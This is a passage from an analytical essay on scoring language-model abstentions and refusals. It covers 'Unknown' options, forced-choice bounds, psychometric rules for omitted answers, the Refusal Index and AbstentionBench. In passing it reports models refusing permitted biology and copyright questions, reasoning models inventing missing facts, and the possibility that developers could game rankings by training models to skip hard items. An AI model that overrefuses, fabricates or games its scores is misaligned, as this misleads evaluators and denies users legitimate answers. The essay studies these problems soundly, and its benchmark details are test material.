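Counting the three outcomes separately shows that wrong answers fell from 20.7% to 6.0% of items and selective accuracy rose from 79% to 91%. Dividing the loss in correct answers by the fall in wrong ones gives a break-even penalty of about 1.35. At L = 3, the models would have scored 17 points per 100 items without "Unknown" and 42 with it. A user for whom errors are harmful might prefer the version that Ling and colleagues regard as damaged.

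The last column of the table tests a simple alternative explanation, that each model either knew an answer or guessed, and that "Unknown" replaced only the guesses. By the correction for guessing, a model with 61.9% accuracy on two-option items knows 61.9 − 38.1 = 23.8% of them. All six predictions are within four points of the measured accuracy, and the averages are 58.7% and 59.5%.

This fit concerns totals, so it can't prove that the models withheld exactly the answers they would have guessed. The 66% accuracy on the second attempt suggests that they also withheld some they knew. But the fit does weaken the example that Ling and colleagues regard as their clearest. GPT-5.4-nano abstained on 69.4% of FLD items, more than the 61.9% it had originally got right, but that accuracy implies that it had guessed on about 76%. When the researchers asked again, the model got 52.5% of the abstained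 items right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With "Unknown" as an option, its accuracy was 23.2%, far below 50%, but it was right three times as often as it was wrong.

The models' written reasoning gives little extra support. A classifier applied to their reasoning on abstained items marked 40.6% as pointing to the correct label and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this split is indistinguishable from an even one.

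### Is the number of options responsible?

The true/false tests differ from the four-option tests in more than the number of options. FLD and FOLIO originally had three labels, with "Unknown" as the correct one when the facts don't settle the hypothesis. Adding "Unknown" restored that label, and the researchers changed the prompt to ask whether the hypothesis was "true, false, or undetermined". In the four-option tests, they added "E. Unknown" to the list and left the instruction unchanged.

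"Unknown" in the logic tests is therefore much closer to "cannot be determined" than to "I don't know". By the definitions used here, it is a substantive option, which makes k equal to 3, and choosing it on a solvable item is an error. Scored this way, adding the option raised the error rate from 20.7% to 40.5%, whereas the rate falls to 6.0% if "Unknown" is not counted as an error. The models' explanations support this reading. When the researchers asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown", the reason given was a lack of information in the question for 94.6% to 100% of the choices, and the model's own inability for almost none.

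The changed prompt may also explain the success of "Cerulean". The instruction still mentioned three possibilities, true, false and undetermined, but the labels were "True", "False" and "Cerulean". A model that judged the hypothesis undetermined therefore had only "Cerulean" left to choose.

One of the paper's examples shows how the third option, "Uncertain", can change the question. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, and the correct label is "False". GPT-5.4-nano answered "Uncertain", reasoning that Jack could be human without being a phone, so the hypothesis didn't follow. Ling and colleagues interpret this as the model reaching "False" in its reasoning and then overriding it in the final answer. But a hypothesis that doesn't follow from the premises may still be true. This one is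 false only if "either a human or a phone" excludes being both; otherwise, "Uncertain" is correct. With only two labels, a model that finds no proof can answer "False" without disproving the hypothesis.

LogiQA is a partial control, because its questions also require logical reasoning but have four options. The questions were hard for the models. GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right without an "Unknown" option. With that option, it chose "Unknown" on 5.6% of the items and was still wrong on 44.2%. So neither logical reasoning nor difficulty is enough to produce frequent abstention. But one of LogiQA's four options is always correct, so "Unknown" has no natural role. The models may also have abstained too rarely on LogiQA, since the correction for guessing implies that GPT-5.4-nano was guessing on about two thirds of the items.

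Song, Yu and Yoon provide another partial control by adding an "Unanswerable" option to two-option questions that were mostly about facts. When the options were statements, GPT-4o withdrew 2% to 5% of its correct answers to questions it knew, but 34% to 63% of its answers where it lacked knowledge. Having two options therefore doesn't by itself make a model abandon most of what it knows. This result may be too favorable, because the researchers identified the known questions with a prompt that already allowed "I don't know", which excluded questions where the model chose that option. The form of the question also mattered, since Qwen2.5 7B withdrew 60% of its correct "No" answers to yes/no questions it knew, compared with 9% when it chose between statements.

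### An experiment to separate the causes

A better experiment would vary the number of options within each kind of task. Each logic item could list four hypotheses, exactly one of which follows from the facts, and the general-knowledge items could be ordinary MMLU questions. The two-option version of each item would keep the right answer and one randomly chosen distractor. Models would answer every version with no extra option, with "I don't know" added, and with "cannot be determined" added, under otherwise identical instructions.

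| Main cause of abstention | Logic, two options | Logic, four options | Knowledge, two options | Knowledge, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having only two options | High | Low | High | Low |
| The logic task | High | High | Low | Low |

If the meaning of the extra option matters most, models would choose "cannot be determined" much more often than "I don't know" on the same items. Another version could present each hypothesis alone as a true-or-false question, to test whether judging a single statement makes the difference.

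The evaluator would first ask each question several times without the extra option, with the answers in different orders, to identify the items that the model solves reliably. If the model abstained on those items once the extra option was added, that would be evidence that the option makes models withhold what they know, since abstentions on other items could just replace guesses. With 500 items per version, an abstention rate of 34.5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a difference as large as the one between Ling and colleagues' two-option and four-option tests would be easy to detect.

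### Why TruthfulQA moved to two options

TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its developers explain its move to two options in the post *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). The main multiple-choice version had paired one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect answers were paraphrases of each other because the developers had written them as reference answers for marking free responses. Evaluators originally scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but it later became common to show the model the whole list and ask it to choose.

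Listing several incorrect answers together allows a shortcut that Alex Turner had analyzed. If two options both state, in different words, that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, neither can be the only correct answer, so a model can eliminate both, or look for the odd one out, without knowing whether the claim is true. The new version therefore presents one correct answer and one incorrect answer that expresses the misconception. The developers chose the incorrect answers by hand and tried to match the two options in format and length. When a model answers incorrectly, the evaluator can now also see which misconception it chose, although some wrong answers will still be guesses.

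The developers compared models on the two versions to see whether past scores had depended on the shortcut. Scores on the two versions were highly correlated, and nearly all models did better with two options. The developers concluded that the extra options had given no clear advantage and that past results were probably valid. But raw scores can't support that conclusion, because the chance level rose from about 17–20% to 50%. A model that reliably answers half the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest would average 60% with five options and 75% with two. Scores could therefore rise even if some models had been using the shortcut. The correlation is better evidence that the two versions rank models similarly, but it would also be high if most models had benefited from the shortcut to a similar degree.

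The higher chance level also makes each item less informative. The new version has answer pairs for only 790 of the original 817 questions, because the other 27 had no suitable incorrect answer.

Removing the paraphrases didn't remove every shortcut. Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 83% on this version without seeing the questions, and they suggest that reducing the number of options may even have made the task easier. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, beat chance with much simpler cues. Without seeing the question, their classifier correctly labels 68.9% of individual answers as true or false, using six features of the answer's wording, including its length, its hedging and the number of negations. Without the count of negations, its accuracy drops to 62.5%. According to the researchers' summary of the paper, 25% of the true answers begin with a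 negation, against 6% of the false ones.

That difference partly reflects the subject, since "No" is often the right answer to a question about a misconception. But it also means a model that generally favors "No" could score above 50% without knowing the facts. On a balanced true/false test, the effect of this label bias would cancel out.

Namjoo and colleagues also provide a program to weaken these cues. It repeatedly removes the pair whose answers differ most in the direction the classifier uses, and refits the classifier after each removal. Once the remaining cues are within a set limit, it restores any pairs it can without exceeding that limit. This leaves 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier's accuracy is 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models stays much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Because there are fewer pairs, the standard error for a model near 50% accuracy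 rises from 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points.

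## Telling ignorance from unwillingness to answer

A model may leave an item unanswered because it doesn't know the answer or because it knows the answer but is unwilling to give it. The count U includes both cases. To separate them, an evaluator needs to know how the model would have scored under forced choice, where it must pick a substantive option on every item. The withheld answers are missing data, but the three counts put bounds on the model's forced-choice score.

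### The range of possible accuracies

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 four-option items right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 30 unanswered. If it had to answer those 30 and kept its other answers, all 30 could be wrong or all 30 could be right. Therefore

C/N ≤ forced-choice accuracy ≤ (C + U)/N,

which here means between 50% and 80%. The range is as wide as the share of non-answers, U/N. Using more items reduces chance variation but doesn't narrow this range.

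A single estimate requires an assumption about the missing answers.

| Treatment of the 30 non-answers | Assumption | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Count them as wrong | The model would get none right | 50% |
| Credit each with 1/k | The model would guess at random | 57.5% |
| Leave them out | The model would do as well as on the items it answered | 71.4% |
| Count them as right | The model would get all of them right | 80% |

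The second estimate is (C + U/k)/N. The same counts would give 65% on two-option items and 53% on ten-option items. The third estimate is selective accuracy.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests models on the same 1,000 four-option items with and without an option to abstain, so its results can be used to test these estimates.

| | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---:|---:|
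| Correct / incorrect / abstained | 30.0% / 13.4% / 56.6% | 41.6% / 31.2% / 27.2% |
| Range for forced-choice accuracy | 30.0–86.6% | 41.6–68.8% |
| Estimate with 1/k credit | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| Estimate leaving non-answers out | 69.1% | 57.1% |
| Measured forced-choice accuracy | 63.7% | 55.1% |

Both measured accuracies fell inside the range and above the 1/k estimate. (The paper also gives Gemma's coverage as 68.8%, which fits only if its incorrect and abstained shares are swapped. Its measured accuracy would then lie about midway between the two estimates.) If GPT-4o's other answers stayed the same, it was right on (63.7 − 30.0)/56.6 ≈ 60% of the items it had declined to answer. By the correction for guessing, it could answer about 46% of those items without guessing.

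The items and the prompt help explain why GPT-4o withheld so many answers. One wrong option on each item was unrelated to the question, such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of an engineering award, so even a model with little knowledge could score above 25%. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

The bounds assume that a model keeps the answers it has already given, which is only roughly true. GPT-4o's preferred option changed on 18% of the items when *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* added the option to abstain. Changing the prompt can also push accuracy outside the bounds. In the SimpleQA experiment, o4-mini's accuracy was slightly below its lower bound when it was prompted to guess.

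### How school assessments treat omitted answers

Large school assessments face the same problem and use different rules to handle it. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students. According to *Treatment of Missing Responses in NAEP*, a 2008 document from the US National Center for Education Statistics, an omitted multiple-choice item earns 1/k of a point, where k is the number of answer options. If a student leaves a run of items blank at the end of a block, NAEP assumes the student didn't reach them and treats them as if they had not been on the test.

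PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, is stricter and scores omitted items as incorrect. The *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (OECD, 2023) defines an omitted item as one that the student skipped before answering a later one. PISA scores "off-task" responses, such as two choices where the item allows one, the same way. It also leaves out items that the student didn't reach.

The 1/k rule is justified if students omit an item only when they could do no better than guess at random. GPT-4o did not meet this condition, because it scored much better than chance on items it had earlier declined to answer.

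Some psychometricians reject both rules. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, describes an argument by Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier that current scores mix ability with test-taking habits. Two countries whose students know equally much could then get different scores because one country's students skip more. The proposed remedy gives each student two hidden traits, an ability and a tendency to respond:

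P(student responds to item i) = logistic(ξ − βᵢ).

Here ξ is the student's tendency to respond, βᵢ measures how strongly the item discourages responses, and the logistic function turns the difference between them into a probability. The model estimates ability separately and allows it to be correlated with ξ. But it assumes that, for a given ξ, students are equally likely to skip an item they would get right and one they would get wrong.

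Robitzsch objects that students may skip an item because they can't solve it. A more general model, named after Mislevy and Wu, lets the chance of skipping depend on whether the student would have answered correctly. Scoring skipped items as wrong fitted the PISA 2018 mathematics data better than the two-trait model did in most countries. However, the link between skipping an item and being unable to solve it was much weaker for multiple-choice items than for those requiring written answers, so a skipped multiple-choice item is weaker evidence of ignorance.

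Robitzsch also objects that if scoring penalizes omissions only lightly, a country could raise its score by teaching students to skip hard items. A developer could do the same with a language model if evaluators ranked models by selective accuracy.

The Mislevy–Wu model also shows why the three counts can't distinguish ignorance from unwillingness to answer in a single language model. Suppose a language model could get 60 of the 100 items right, and declines 10 of those and 20 of the other 40. It gets 50 correct and 20 incorrect, and leaves 30 unanswered. A language model that could get only 50 right, and declines 30 of the other 50, produces the same counts. School assessments use data from thousands of students to estimate such patterns, whereas an evaluator can ask a language model the same questions again.

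### Asking again

Two invented models both have the counts 50, 20 and 30 on four-option items. The evaluator examines the 30 non-answers in four ways.

| Check on the 30 non-answers | Model S | Model T |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right when the evaluator requires an answer | 8 | 25 |
| Declined again in at least 9 of 10 repeats | 14 | 29 |
| Among the hardest third of the items | 23 | 9 |
| On sensitive topics | 5 | 28 |

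Model S was probably ignorant, since 8 correct answers out of 30 is close to the expected result of random guessing. Model T knew most of the answers and was probably unwilling to give them. Forced-choice accuracy is 58% for Model S and 75% for Model T.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, turned the first check into a standard method for short factual questions. In the first pass, the model may decline to answer. The second pass repeats only the declined questions, with an instruction to always answer. The researchers sort the questions by whether the model first declined and whether its answer was right, then use the counts to estimate the Refusal Index, a rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions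 it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means declining is unrelated to error. By this method, Model S has an index of about 0.6 and Model T about −0.2.

The prompt's level of caution affects the refusal rate much more than the index. Across four prompts and five models, the refusal rate varied by 39% of its average and the index by 9%. More cautious prompts made models decline more often but hardly improved their choice of which questions to decline. A model's family predicted its index better than its size or accuracy did, and the two Claude models had the highest values.

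Pan and colleagues warn that the index may not apply to safety refusals. Model T's negative value could mislead readers into thinking the model is poor at recognizing what it doesn't know, when it is declining for another reason. The second pass also counts a repeated refusal as incorrect, so if Model T had refused all 30 questions again, the method would have recorded 30 errors and made the model look ignorant. On a test that includes sensitive topics, evaluators should report repeated refusals separately and give the range of accuracies that are still possible.

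A correct second answer may be a lucky guess or a product of the new prompt, as with the true/false items that Ling and colleagues re-asked. One control is to re-ask some items the model had already answered, using the same forced-choice prompt. If accuracy on those items rises too, the prompt is improving answers as well as eliciting answers the model had withheld.

An evaluator can also collect a model's answers first and then make the model more cautious. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) did this with 13 models on questions that the reports could answer. Adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led to 272 new abstentions. The models' earlier answers to those questions averaged 0.701 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answer, compared with 0.745 for the questions they still answered. The difference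 wasn't statistically significant, so the answers the models stopped giving were mostly about as good as the ones they kept.

Repeating an item with an unchanged prompt tests whether the non-answer is stable. Pan and colleagues asked each question 100 times to estimate how often a model declines it. A model that declines 50 times out of 100 is probably close to its threshold for answering, or there may be an intermittent technical fault. One that declines every time could be following a safety rule or reliably detecting that it lacks the answer, so stability alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

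As with the rotated KoBBQ options, evaluators should compare the results of repeated tests item by item as well as in total. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that can't be answered from the image provided, counts how many items switch between an answer and each type of refusal when the instructions change. It also flags responses that contain both a refusal and an attempted answer.

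### Looking for patterns by subject and difficulty

Ignorance should produce more non-answers on hard items, while unwillingness should produce them on particular topics, however easy the items are. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own confidence, illustrates the second pattern. It counts any response without a readable choice from A to D as a refusal and scores it as if the model had 25% confidence, following the 1/k rule. Most refusals came from questions that asked the model to look up a word in a text, and in most of those cases the model declined to reproduce copyrighted works. That score describes these refusals poorly, because the model may know the word but be unwilling to repeat it.

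The evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's own non-answers, such as other models' accuracy under forced choice. Even if non-answers show no clear trend with difficulty, they may still reflect ignorance, because a model may be unsure about an easy item or wrongly confident about a hard one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o's confidence on an item predicted its abstentions far better than the item's difficulty did.

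The most direct test of unwillingness is to compare how often a model declines questions on sensitive and harmless topics, but this works only if the two sets of questions are equally hard. A model might decline more questions about dangerous microbes than about garden plants because the microbiology questions are more specialized. The evaluator can compare the difficulty of the two sets using models that answer both, or by re-asking the declined questions. If the model declines far more of the sensitive questions but its forced-choice accuracy is the same on both sets, ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

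A model's refusal rate in one question format is a poor guide to its rate in another, so a model that refuses nothing on a multiple-choice test may still refuse to discuss the same subject elsewhere. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that two small models almost never refused multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that they often refused in open-ended form, and answered them about as accurately as the rest. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) found that refusal in surveys of models' preferences also depended on the combination of model and question format.

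### A biology score lowered by refusals

*LABBench2*, part of the Inspect Evals collection of tests for the Inspect software, reports a June 2026 run of GPT-5.2 on a benchmark of biology research tasks that aren't multiple-choice. GPT-5.2 answered 4 of 14 questions about cloning (copying DNA segments) correctly, a score of 28.6%. But it declined about 40% of the questions on biosecurity grounds, and according to a note with the results, the low score is partly due to refusals.

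Forty percent of 14 questions is between 5 and 6. If GPT-5.2 declined 6, it answered 8 and got 4 right. Its accuracy with no refusals could have been anywhere from 4/14 to 10/14 (29% to 71%). The published standard error of 12.5 points covers only chance variation, not this uncertainty. The score exactly matched the one in the benchmark's original report, so reproducing a result doesn't show that it measures ability alone.

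On other parts of the benchmark, the refusals came from the grading model. Following Inspect's scoring policy, Inspect Evals left those items unscored, which removed 9 of 168 questions about scientific literature and 2 of 125 about laboratory protocols.

A missing answer on a school test may reflect neither ignorance nor unwillingness to answer. NAEP recorded unusually many missing multiple-choice answers in its 2025 long-term trend assessments. According to NCES's *Results from Additional Quality Control Procedures to Capture Missing Student Responses*, some students had answered but had circled the oval or marked it with a check or an X instead of filling it in.

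### Precision and recall of abstention

So far, every item has had a correct answer. Some tests also include questions that a model should decline, which makes it possible to judge its abstentions directly. Suppose 40 of 100 invented questions are unanswerable:

| | Model abstained | Model answered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Should abstain | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Should answer | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Recall is the share of questions that required abstention on which the model abstained, here 24/40 = 60%. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate, here 24/30 = 80%. A model that abstains on every question has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 40%.

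Precision depends on the proportion of questions that are unanswerable. If only 10 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and the model abstained at the same rates, it would abstain correctly on 6 and wrongly on 9, so its precision would fall to 40%. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests models with and without access to retrieved documents, avoids this problem by reporting the share of answerable questions that a model attempts. In the example, that share is 54/60 = 90%, and it doesn't change with the proportion of unanswerable questions.

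An evaluator can also base "should abstain" on the model instead of the question, so that a model should decline any item it would get wrong. Model S should then have abstained on 42 items: the 20 it got wrong and the 22 it declined and then got wrong when re-asked. Its recall is 22/42 = 52% and its precision is 22/30 = 73%. Model T's recall is 5/25 = 20% and its precision is 5/30 = 17%. These labels depend on the forced-choice prompt and on lucky guesses, whereas labels based on the question are the same for every model.

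### AbstentionBench

The largest test of this kind is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, built from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question contains a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
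- The accompanying text or problem leaves out a necessary fact.
- It isn't clear what the user is asking.

Sixteen of the datasets, including BBQ, cover general subjects. The other four cover math and science. The researchers made three of these by taking questions from GPQA, MMLU and a set of school math problems and deleting the information needed to answer them. The benchmark also includes answerable questions.

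A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The broad definition of abstention includes responses that point out a problem or add caveats while giving a partial answer. Some of these would count as answers in a three-way score.

The researchers found little benefit from larger models. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. They also compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the decline extended to math and science, where the training had improved accuracy. The models often invented the missing information, and they sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in their final answer.

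Increasing the reasoning budget of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy, but its abstention generally stayed the same or got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training that rewards only correct answers teaches models to respond confidently. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model, with little loss of precision.

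The researchers focused on recall because precision was generally high. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench* reports a rerun of Llama 3.1 8B on a smaller sample, with 66% recall but only 54% precision, so nearly half of the recorded abstentions were on answerable questions. Some of these may be the judge's errors. If half the questions were unanswerable, and a model abstained on half of those and never on the others, a judge that mislabeled 12% of all responses would lower the model's measured precision from 100% to 81%.

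A later paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), supports the finding about reasoning, though not for every model. It compared six pairs of reasoning models and their ordinary versions. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, a result driven by four of the pairs, and the gap between the two skills was larger in the reasoning models. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved their abstention, so reasoning doesn't have to make abstention worse.

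*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed format, which a program can detect without a judge. The researchers tested it on 8,220 AbstentionBench prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The benchmark labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so it doesn't identify answerable questions that are too hard for the model. Declining such a question lowers precision, even if the model would otherwise have answered it incorrectly.

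Not every response that declines to answer admits ignorance. *DeclineCraft* found that 32.4% of responses to its unanswerable questions denied the question's premise when models had no retrieved documents. The answers were on pages newer than the benchmark's cut-off date, so a model that denied the premise was usually making a false claim about something it hadn't learned. A single round of retrieval reduced the share to 13.8%, and most model families then mainly replied that they didn't know.
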